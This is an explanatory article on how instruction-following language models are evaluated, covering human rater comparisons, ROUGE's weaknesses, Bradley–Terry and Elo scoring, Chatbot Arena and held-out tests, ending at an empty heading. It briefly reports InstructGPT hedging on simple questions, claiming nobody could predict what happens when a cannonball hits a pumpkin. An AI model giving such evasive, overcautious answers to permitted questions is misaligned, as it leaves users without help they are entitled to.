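# Evaluating instruction-following language models: human raters, preference comparisons and held-out tests compared with model judges

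## Why free-form answers cannot be scored against an answer key

An instruction-following language model is a computer program that reads a written request and writes an answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Evaluating a model means measuring how good its answers are, usually to compare it with a rival or with its own previous version. This is easy when a request has a single correct answer, such as 391 for 17 times 23, because a short script can mark thousands of attempts without anybody reading them.

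Most requests look more like the request to list five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives as an illustration of what OpenAI's customers typed. One good answer might propose practical changes, such as taking a course or moving to another team. Another might offer five questions to think over before changing anything. The two could have almost no words in common, and which is better depends on who is asking. A reader can quickly spot a bad answer, such as one that gives only four ideas or repeats one idea in five wordings, but nobody could write out all the good answers in advance.

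Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by type and classed about 57% as open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 18% were classification or question answering, the types most likely to have an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues argue that the public test sets of the time had more of these than of open-ended tasks because their designers had picked tasks that a program could mark.

Asking an expert for the right answer does not help much either. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick the best of four machine-written texts. On two of the tasks, the researchers who had designed the exercise agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They wrote that their questions had no "unambiguous ground truth".

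### How a model learns to follow instructions

The starting point is a pretrained model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model can produce fluent text on almost any subject, but it has learned to continue documents. Given the line about career enthusiasm, it may well produce more lines like it, since on a web page that line could easily be one item in a list of writing exercises.

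Three further steps turn it into an instruction-following model. The figures here come from Ouyang and colleagues, who called their models InstructGPT.

1. **Demonstrations.** Some 40 contractors wrote out the kind of answer they would want to see. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This yields what the literature calls the supervised model.
2. **Reward model.** The contractors next ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, a second model learned to give any answer a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.
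3. **Reinforcement learning.** The supervised model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all.

The reward model is only an approximation of what the contractors like, so the third step includes a brake. The quantity that training maximises is

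$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reward model's score. The fraction compares how probable the answer is under the model in training, π, with how probable it was under the supervised model, π_SFT. If the new model produces an answer far more readily than the old one did, the second term pulls the total down, however high *r* may be. The constant β sets how hard it pulls. Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new rankings on the improved model's answers.

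### Counting shared words

Researchers had long evaluated summaries and translations with a cheaper method, in which a person writes a reference answer and a program counts how many words, or short runs of words, the machine's text shares with it. The usual metric of this type is ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reprints a Reddit post that shows what such a count measures. A 20-year-old about to go on a first date, cycling to the beach, asks for tips. The 21-word reference summary describes the writer as "terrified". A supervised model's summary mentions a girl the writer had met a few days ago and asks what to bring. A model trained with human feedback wrote that this was a first ever date, that they were cycling, and that the writer was nervous and excited.

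In its simplest form, ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. For both summaries here, that is 11 out of 21, or 52%. The matches are mostly words like "going", "to", "the" and "what". "Nervous" doesn't count because the reference has "terrified", and the bicycles don't count because the reference doesn't mention them. Adding "not" before "going to the beach" would leave the score at 52%, even though it changes the meaning.

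To test the metric, Stiennon and colleagues asked human raters to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, both written by the same model. They then checked how often the metric and other automatic rules made the same choice. The table gives the results for two models with 6.7 billion parameters each.

| Agreement with a rater's choice | Pairs from the supervised model | Pairs from the model trained on human feedback |
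|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Pick the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Pick the higher ROUGE score | 56.9% | 49.9% |

When raters choose between two summaries, a coin toss agrees with them 50% of the time. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on the supervised model's summaries, no better than choosing the longer text. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to chance. Some of this drop must have occurred because those pairs were harder to tell apart. The raters' agreement with each other also fell by about ten points, to 60.4%, although that figure has a standard error of nearly six points. But the reward model still matched raters 62% of the time on the same summaries, which indicates that they differed in quality in ways word overlap did not capture.

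A likely reason is that the model's summaries were often better than the human-written references, which made similarity to a reference a poor guide to quality. Raters preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the references roughly 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

Stiennon and colleagues found an odder case with news articles. Raters gave the references, which came from the highlights on news sites, 5.54 out of 7, but gave the article's first three sentences, copied out, 6.23. The researchers went through 20 of the references to see why, and found that 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

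ROUGE can also rank whole models in the wrong order. On the Reddit posts, raters preferred the feedback-trained models to the supervised ones, but the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores. When the researchers used ROUGE as a target, generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with the reward model. On news articles, however, ROUGE scores matched the raters' judgment that the feedback-trained models handled the new material better than models trained on Reddit summaries alone.

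Researchers still use word-overlap metrics despite these problems. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU and ROUGE were still main indicators. They attribute this partly to old datasets, which typically supply one reference per item, and partly to convenience. They recommend newer metrics such as BERTScore, which compare meaning instead of exact wording. These metrics deal with differences in wording, such as "nervous" and "terrified", but help much less with the career request, where a second good answer may recommend something different from the reference.

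### Asking for a verdict

The alternative to an answer key is to have a rater read the answers. In most evaluations of this kind, the evaluator takes a prompt, preferably one held out of training, and collects answers to it from two models. The rater reads both and gives a verdict, such as that the second is better. After a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score, such as the percentage of comparisons that one model won. Much the same process, run on training prompts, produces the rankings used to train the reward model.

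Ziegler and colleagues began this line of work at OpenAI in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About 5,000 human choices were enough to teach it to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Summarising took 60,000 choices and went less well, because the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The raters liked this copying more than the researchers did.

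Stiennon and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, tried to close that gap the following year. They used bigger models, sent raters comparisons in large batches, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to whatever customers asked for, and raters clearly preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3.

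In 2023, human raters began to be replaced by model judges, which are language models that read the answers and judge them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice to the test set MT-Bench and the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. Yang and colleagues found that under 1% of text-generation papers used model judges before 2023 and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. But papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to also report human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and venue, so model judges were not simply a substitute for human raters.

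### Reliability, validity and cost

Comparing the two kinds of evaluator takes some vocabulary from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things without a key, intelligence and political ideology among them. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduce it with something simpler, a person's height. Readings from a ruler vary a little, because of the angle or a slip of the hand, but if the ruler is sound the errors cancel out and the average of many readings approaches the true height. Heights on dating sites are another matter. Men and women both overstate theirs, men more often and by more. One formula can cover both cases:

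$$\hat{h}_n = h + b + \varepsilon_n$$

Here *h* is the true height, *ĥₙ* the *n*th reading, *εₙ* a random error that changes from one reading to the next, and *b* a systematic error that stays the same. If the random errors are independent with standard deviation σ, averaging *N* readings reduces the random error to about σ/√*N* but does not change *b*.

Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and random error reduces it. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which applies these ideas to model judges, ties validity to systematic error. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. ROUGE, for example, gives the same summary an identical score each time, which no human rater could guarantee, but its scores for the feedback-trained model's summaries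 predicted raters' preferences no better than chance.

Evaluators can check reliability fairly easily by repeating the measurement, but validity is harder to check. Height can be measured directly with a tape measure, but Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that abstract qualities like helpfulness have no directly observable scores that everybody accepts. Evaluators therefore need indirect evidence, such as whether the scores agree with another measure that people already trust or predict something that can be observed later. Validity may also change with the setting, so a method that works for summaries of Reddit posts needs to be checked again before anyone uses it on medical advice.

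Researchers have nearly always checked model judges against the verdicts of human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this shows little unless the raters' verdicts are themselves valid, and they cite reviews of human evaluation that found vague instructions and criteria that changed from study to study. The raters therefore need to be examined as closely as the judges, though the objection does not invalidate the comparison.

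Cost, the remaining measure, covers money, time and the attention of skilled people. It affects the other two measures because it limits the number of verdicts. By the formula above, more verdicts reduce the random error but not the systematic error, so a low-cost evaluator can produce a very steady score that is still wrong. Human verdicts took a lot of work from the start. The training comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of raters' time, plus a good deal of the researchers' own. As a result, they could not run the obvious control of spending the same effort on human-written summaries and training a model to imitate those.

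## Comparing answers in pairs and turning the choices into scores

Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data also carry out its main evaluation. For each prompt, a web page showed a contractor the customer's request and one answer at a time. The contractor rated the answer from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), then answered yes/no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, kept to any constraint in the request (such as a limit of two paragraphs) and made things up. Other questions covered sexual or violent content, harmful advice and whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. After rating every answer separately, the contractor saw them all together and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

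The researchers' written guide defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer addresses the question the customer meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" rejects the premise, and the guide counts a reply that the reason is unclear as misleading. A harmless answer avoids abuse, threats and bad practical advice.

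When these criteria conflicted in the final evaluation, the guide ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. An answer could still rank higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, contractors had to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

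While collecting the training data, the researchers asked raters to put helpfulness first. Any other order would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. If a customer wanted a leaflet that exaggerates what a vitamin pill can do, a persuasive one would rank high under the training rules and low under the test rules. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used in the final evaluation, which if anything made the evaluation harder for InstructGPT. A different rating guide could also have produced different percentages from the same answers.

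### What the raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues compared each model with a fixed baseline, the supervised model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer to the baseline's. The researchers chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. If the baseline were very weak, two good models might both beat it 98% of the time, and nobody could tell which was better.

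They also compared some models directly. The table shows the results for the largest InstructGPT model, with 95% confidence intervals. All the models it was compared with also had 175 billion parameters.

| Opponent | Comparisons in which raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 trained on the FLAN tasks | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 trained on the T0 tasks | 79 ± 4% |
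| Supervised model (the baseline) | 73.4 ± 2% |

A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the request, so that a model that only continues text is more likely to continue with an answer. For a fair comparison with GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples, and the team kept the set with the highest reward-model score. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification, rewritten as instructions.

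Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On this measure, training on human feedback improved the model's answers more than making the model over a hundred times bigger.

The yes/no questions helped explain the preference. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, raters found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often and was less likely to miss the instruction altogether. Most of the other problems on the list, such as violent content, were too rare to show a significant difference between the models.

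The prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. The results also did not depend on the contractors who had supplied the training data, since a separate group of raters had similar preferences.

The raters had not written the prompts, which is a harder problem to fix. Somebody who asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career knows whether they can afford a sabbatical, but a contractor reading the request has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters could misjudge what the customer wanted. Adding more raters would not solve this if they all guessed the same way.

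Harm was harder still to judge from the text alone. Early in the project, contractors marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. An abusive message can hurt somebody if a chatbot sends it, but may be useful for training a filter against abuse. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones about sexual content, violence and insults to protected groups. These are easier to answer consistently but cover less, so an answer could pass all of them and still do harm.

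### Pairs, rankings and marks

InstructGPT's raters scored and ranked answers, and the researchers converted the rankings into pairwise comparisons. These formats involve different tasks for the rater and give the evaluator different information.

Pairwise comparison requires the least of raters. One rater's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairs for their public website because they could not get a large crowd of strangers to apply a single grading standard.

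Rankings are a quicker way to collect pairs. A ranking of *K* answers without ties contains

$$\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairwise comparisons, so InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers yielded between 6 and 36 each. A contractor who ranks nine answers reads nine texts, whereas 36 separate pairs would contain 72.

But those 36 comparisons contain less information than 36 separate verdicts. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the rater doesn't choose between A and C independently. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, while 36 independent choices could turn out in about 69 billion ways. Ouyang and colleagues tried shuffling all the pairs together as separate training examples. Because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, learning quirks of those particular examples.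 They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

Marking each answer on a scale can show whether the best one is any good, which comparing pairs or ranking answers cannot. Raters can also mark several qualities separately. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained model did better than the supervised one on all four, especially coverage. It received a perfect overall mark 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human-written references.

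Marks are also useful when two models write at different lengths. A rater may prefer a longer summary because it is better written or because it has room for more detail. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts in pairs, differences in length explained about a third of the feedback-trained model's lead over the supervised model. For news articles they used marks, which let them plot quality against length and compare summaries of similar length from different models. In that comparison, the feedback-trained model nearly matched one trained specifically on news summaries.

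An evaluator who uses marks has to choose a scale, and the choice affects the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models mark the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so a 3.5 on the shortest scale could have been given as exactly 7 or 70 on the others. The researchers compared the students' average marks with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks are identical and falls if they order the items differently or if one set is higher than the other. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

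That is weak support for always using 0–5, because each type of task had only 25 items in this comparison and the 0–10 scale gave the best agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. The evidence that scales are not interchangeable is stronger. When a model marked the same items on all three scales, the correlation between its marks averaged 0.958 for moral dilemmas but 0.740 for MT-Bench. Some of that inconsistency probably came from randomness in the models' output, which their settings allowed.

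Pairwise comparisons can also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which model judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and one in which leading judges' preferences were inconsistent in roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose raters compare a model with a baseline *n* times, and the model wins *W* comparisons and ties *T*. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate and its standard error are

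$$\hat p=\frac{W+T/2}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the win rate that an unlimited number of similar comparisons would give. The formula slightly overstates this error when there are ties.

The widely used test set AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. If a model wins about half of 805 comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√805, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, here about 3.5 points, so a result of 52% is compatible with the model being slightly worse than the baseline. To reduce the margin to 2 points, an evaluator needs (1.96 × 0.5/0.02)² comparisons, or about 2,400. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 9,600.

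These calculations explain why the InstructGPT results were convincing despite a fairly small test. By the same formula, a margin of 3 percentage points around 85% corresponds to about 540 independent comparisons. That is more than enough when the true win rate is far from 50%, but too few to separate two models of nearly equal quality.

Comparing two models through a shared baseline adds error. If each win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces the error in the difference, because an unusually easy or hard prompt tends to affect both in the same direction.

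The formula also treats every comparison as independent. If an evaluator collects *m* verdicts on each prompt and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With four verdicts on each of 600 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 2,400 verdicts give about the same precision as 960 independent ones. If the budget covers a fixed number of verdicts, using them on new prompts reduces the error of a win rate more than repeating verdicts on old ones.

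### From pairs to a ranking

Win rates against one baseline work well for a handful of models. With a hundred models there are 4,950 possible pairs, and most will have few direct comparisons or none. Evaluators then use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, which gives each language model a single score θ. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

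$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are easier to work with. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, so adding differences means multiplying odds. Say A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Even if A and C were never compared, multiplying these gives predicted odds of 3.5 for A against C, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 78%.

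In real data, the direct comparisons will not match such predictions exactly. A computer therefore searches for the scores that make all the recorded choices together most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the evaluator can fix one model's score at any convenient number, such as zero.

Reward models use the same formula as leaderboards, but they score single answers rather than whole models. During InstructGPT's training, the difference between two answers' scores represented the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other.

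The InstructGPT results allow a rough test of such predictions. InstructGPT beat the baseline 73.4% of the time, and the model trained on T0 beat it 26.8% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, InstructGPT should therefore beat the T0 model about 88% of the time, but it won 79 ± 4% of direct comparisons. For the FLAN model, which beat the baseline 29.8% of the time, the prediction is about 87% and the direct result was 78 ± 4%. The formula ranked the models correctly but overstated the differences between them. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain discrepancies this large between predictions and results, though ties or differences between the sets of prompts may explain part of them.

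Leaderboards usually present Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 400 points on that scale means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. In the example above, A is 147 points ahead of B, and B is 70 points ahead of C.

The Elo system itself works differently, because it updates the ratings after every game:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A-E_A).$$

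Here *S_A* is A's result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), *E_A* is the result that the current ratings predicted and *K* sets the size of the step. If two players start at 1,000 points with *K* = 32 and win one game each, the player who won the second game ends up about three points ahead. Giving later games more weight makes some sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a language model with fixed parameters does not improve, so there is no reason for later votes to count for more. Chatbot Arena started with Elo ratings, but Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry scores, which they considered better for statistical estimation.

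#### Ties and circular preferences

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, and the usual ways of handling them give different scores. If A wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40, counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties gives A 40 wins out of 60 and a lead of 120 points. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* uses half-wins in its analysis of Arena votes, while Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties when training their reward model. Scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators treated ties the same way.

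A more basic problem is that Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time over equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The formula then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the observed split is 60–40 in each.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Different prompts can have the same effect, for example if one model is best at code, another at fiction and another at giving advice. No single ranking can represent such preferences, however many votes are collected, but separate rankings for each kind of prompt may help.

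### Live votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research collaboration between several universities. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one answer is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

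In Arena, the person who votes also wrote the prompt, which solves one of InstructGPT's problems. But voters have no training and no guide telling them to put truthfulness first, and nobody checks whether they read both answers to the end. A visitor who wants a confident reply may well vote for a false one. An Arena score therefore measures what these visitors like, which may differ from what an InstructGPT contractor would have approved.

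The site also chooses which models meet. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. If the votes on a pair have standard deviation σ and there are already *n* of them, the probability of showing that pair again is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

With equal σ, a pair with 100 votes is about a thousand times as likely to be shown as a pair with 10,000. Without a correction, the pairs shown most often would dominate the fit. The calculation therefore divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so a vote on a pair shown twice as often counts half as much.

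Chiang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each score, using a method that remains valid in large samples even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In that case, the interval describes the uncertainty of the best-fitting score but does not show that the formula fits badly.

The example in *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboard of Arena (called LMArena for a time), shows how much these intervals matter. In a sample of votes on models from 2025, Grok 4 came third with 1,093 points and an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Only the leader's interval lay wholly above Grok 4's, and the intervals of five lower-placed models overlapped with it, so Grok 4 could have belonged anywhere from second to eighth among the ten models listed. Arena now prints this range, which it calls the rank spread, next to each model's rank.

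Presentation may also influence visitors' votes. An extended version of the Bradley–Terry model adds terms for differences in length and formatting to the difference in scores, so that a model gets less credit for long answers with many headings. When Arena first made this correction in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The correction removes any effect on votes that correlates with length and formatting, including any real benefit that readers get from a well-organised or more complete answer.

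#### Voters who become harder to please

The button for "both are bad" does not fit a pairwise ranking, because it is a verdict on quality in absolute terms. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves such votes out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used them to compare absolute and relative verdicts from the same voters. They took 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. In their account, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches a threshold *r*:

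$$\text{both bad if}\quad \max(q_A,q_B)<r,$$

where *q_A* and *q_B* are the qualities of the answers as the voter sees them. If *r* rises while the models stay the same, more votes should go to "both are bad", but there is no particular reason for the preference between the two answers to change.

That is roughly what they found. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

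Visitors might instead have started to ask harder questions, or sceptics might have replaced the early enthusiasts. Chen and colleagues still found the rise after adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and also among voters they could follow over time. Both checks are imperfect, because their data had only labels for the prompts, not the text, and they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. But harder prompts or new voters would have to explain a similar rise across seven languages and nearly every model that voters judged often.

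The result is a strong argument for using pairs to compare models over time. A model drawn from the battles of August 2024 would have won about 78% of the time against one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% between those months, so an evaluator who tracked only that figure would have missed the improvement. Absolute verdicts remain usable if the evaluator keeps some old models in the test. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for the rising standard, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

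#### Arena in 2026

The site, now called Arena, has grown into a business. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Its customers include companies whose models it ranks. These companies can also test unreleased models on the site under code names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. They can therefore select models to do well on the leaderboard. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard. The company publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but not on all the votes.

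The scores at the top are now very close. The table uses the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026 reported in 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site. The last column shows the share of votes the leader should win against each model, calculated from the difference in points.

| Rank | Model | Score | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
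| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52.0% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53.4% |
| 18 (tied) | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1490 | 55.3% |

If visitors compared the first model with the eighteenth, they would prefer the eighteenth about 45% of the time. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of one another. A two-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%, and it would take more than 100,000 direct comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. For someone choosing a model, price or performance on a particular kind of task will usually matter more than a few places in the ranking.

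Arena now measures more than votes. For models that work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score based on how often their commands fail. According to its *Product Changelog*, the company has also offered rankings from reward models since 30 July 2026. These models are based on millions of users' preferences and apply those earlier choices to new answers, so no new votes are needed.

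## Held-out prompts, users, tasks and raters

A win rate comes from particular prompts and raters, but the model's later users will have other requests and tastes. To find out how far a result carries over, evaluators keep some prompts, users, tasks or raters out of training and test the model on them. The model should do about as well on this new material as on its training examples if it has learned a general skill, but it will do badly if it has only memorised those examples.

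The difficulty of a held-out test depends on what the evaluator withholds from training. Suppose the test includes a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, and the training data includes the same customer's request for six ways to enjoy a dull job. The test prompt is new, but a model could answer it well without generalizing much. Withholding all of this customer's prompts would make the test harder, and withholding every request for ideas would make it harder still.

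### New customers

A shop that uses a language model to write product descriptions might send the same request a thousand times, changing only the name of the product. If an evaluator picked test prompts at random, nearly every one from this shop would have hundreds of near-copies in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by splitting InstructGPT's data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from each customer. The cap stops a few heavy users from dominating the result, but it also means the test does not reflect how much each customer used the model.

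The test customers were much like the training customers. Both groups typed their prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, and the researchers used no data from finished products. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' contacts. More than 96% of the data was in English. The split by customer therefore shows that InstructGPT worked for new customers of this kind, but it provides little evidence about other users, such as schoolchildren writing in Spanish.

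It also could not remove the disadvantage to GPT-3, since all these customers were writing for early versions of InstructGPT. In the extra test on prompts written for GPT-3, the researchers left out few-shot GPT-3 because the customers had already designed their prompts to suit a model that continues text. The larger versions of InstructGPT did slightly worse on these prompts than on those from InstructGPT customers, but kept their lead.

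### New raters

A model trained on the preferences of about 40 contractors could learn their quirks, which would inflate its win rate if the same contractors judged its answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had supplied no training data. This group came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test, and it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

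The researchers also checked whether reward models could predict the choices of raters they had not been trained on. They divided the training contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the choices of the left-out contractors, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the contractors they had trained on. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models kept about 88% of their gain over guessing (19.6 of 22.4 points), which means that most of what they had learned was preferences the contractors shared.

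Neither check can detect a bias that all the raters share. Most contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The five groups had passed the same screening test, which partly measured agreement with the researchers, and worked from the same written guide. If the guide led everybody to reward cautious answers, for instance, new raters who followed it would reward them too. Ouyang and colleagues suspect something like this happened, because InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately.

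### New types of task

Other researchers had withheld whole types of task from training. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. One cluster was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Before testing a model on this task, the researchers trained it on the other clusters, except for the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is too similar.

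This strict definition of a new task takes a lot of computation to apply, because each cluster tested needs its own model. One round of training took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. The resulting FLAN models beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. But training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the withheld tasks, which a test on familiar tasks would probably have missed. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

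Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a single model, T0, and withheld four types of task from it. They acknowledge that the boundaries between types are fuzzy. Datasets described as measuring common sense, for example, range from school science to American cultural norms. They withheld sentence completion partly because it may be too similar to natural language inference, another of the withheld types. Training on sentence completion could have given the model practice at a task it was not supposed to have seen.

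Tasks can also overlap by using the same text. One task might ask for the answer to a question about a passage, and another might ask for a question about the same passage. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) withheld 12 categories for testing, which contained 154 of their 1,616 tasks. To prevent this overlap, they also removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 tasks for training in English. Their model, Tk-Instruct, kept improving on new instructions as they added different training tasks, but more than about 64 examples of each task did not help.

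### Opposite winners on two tests

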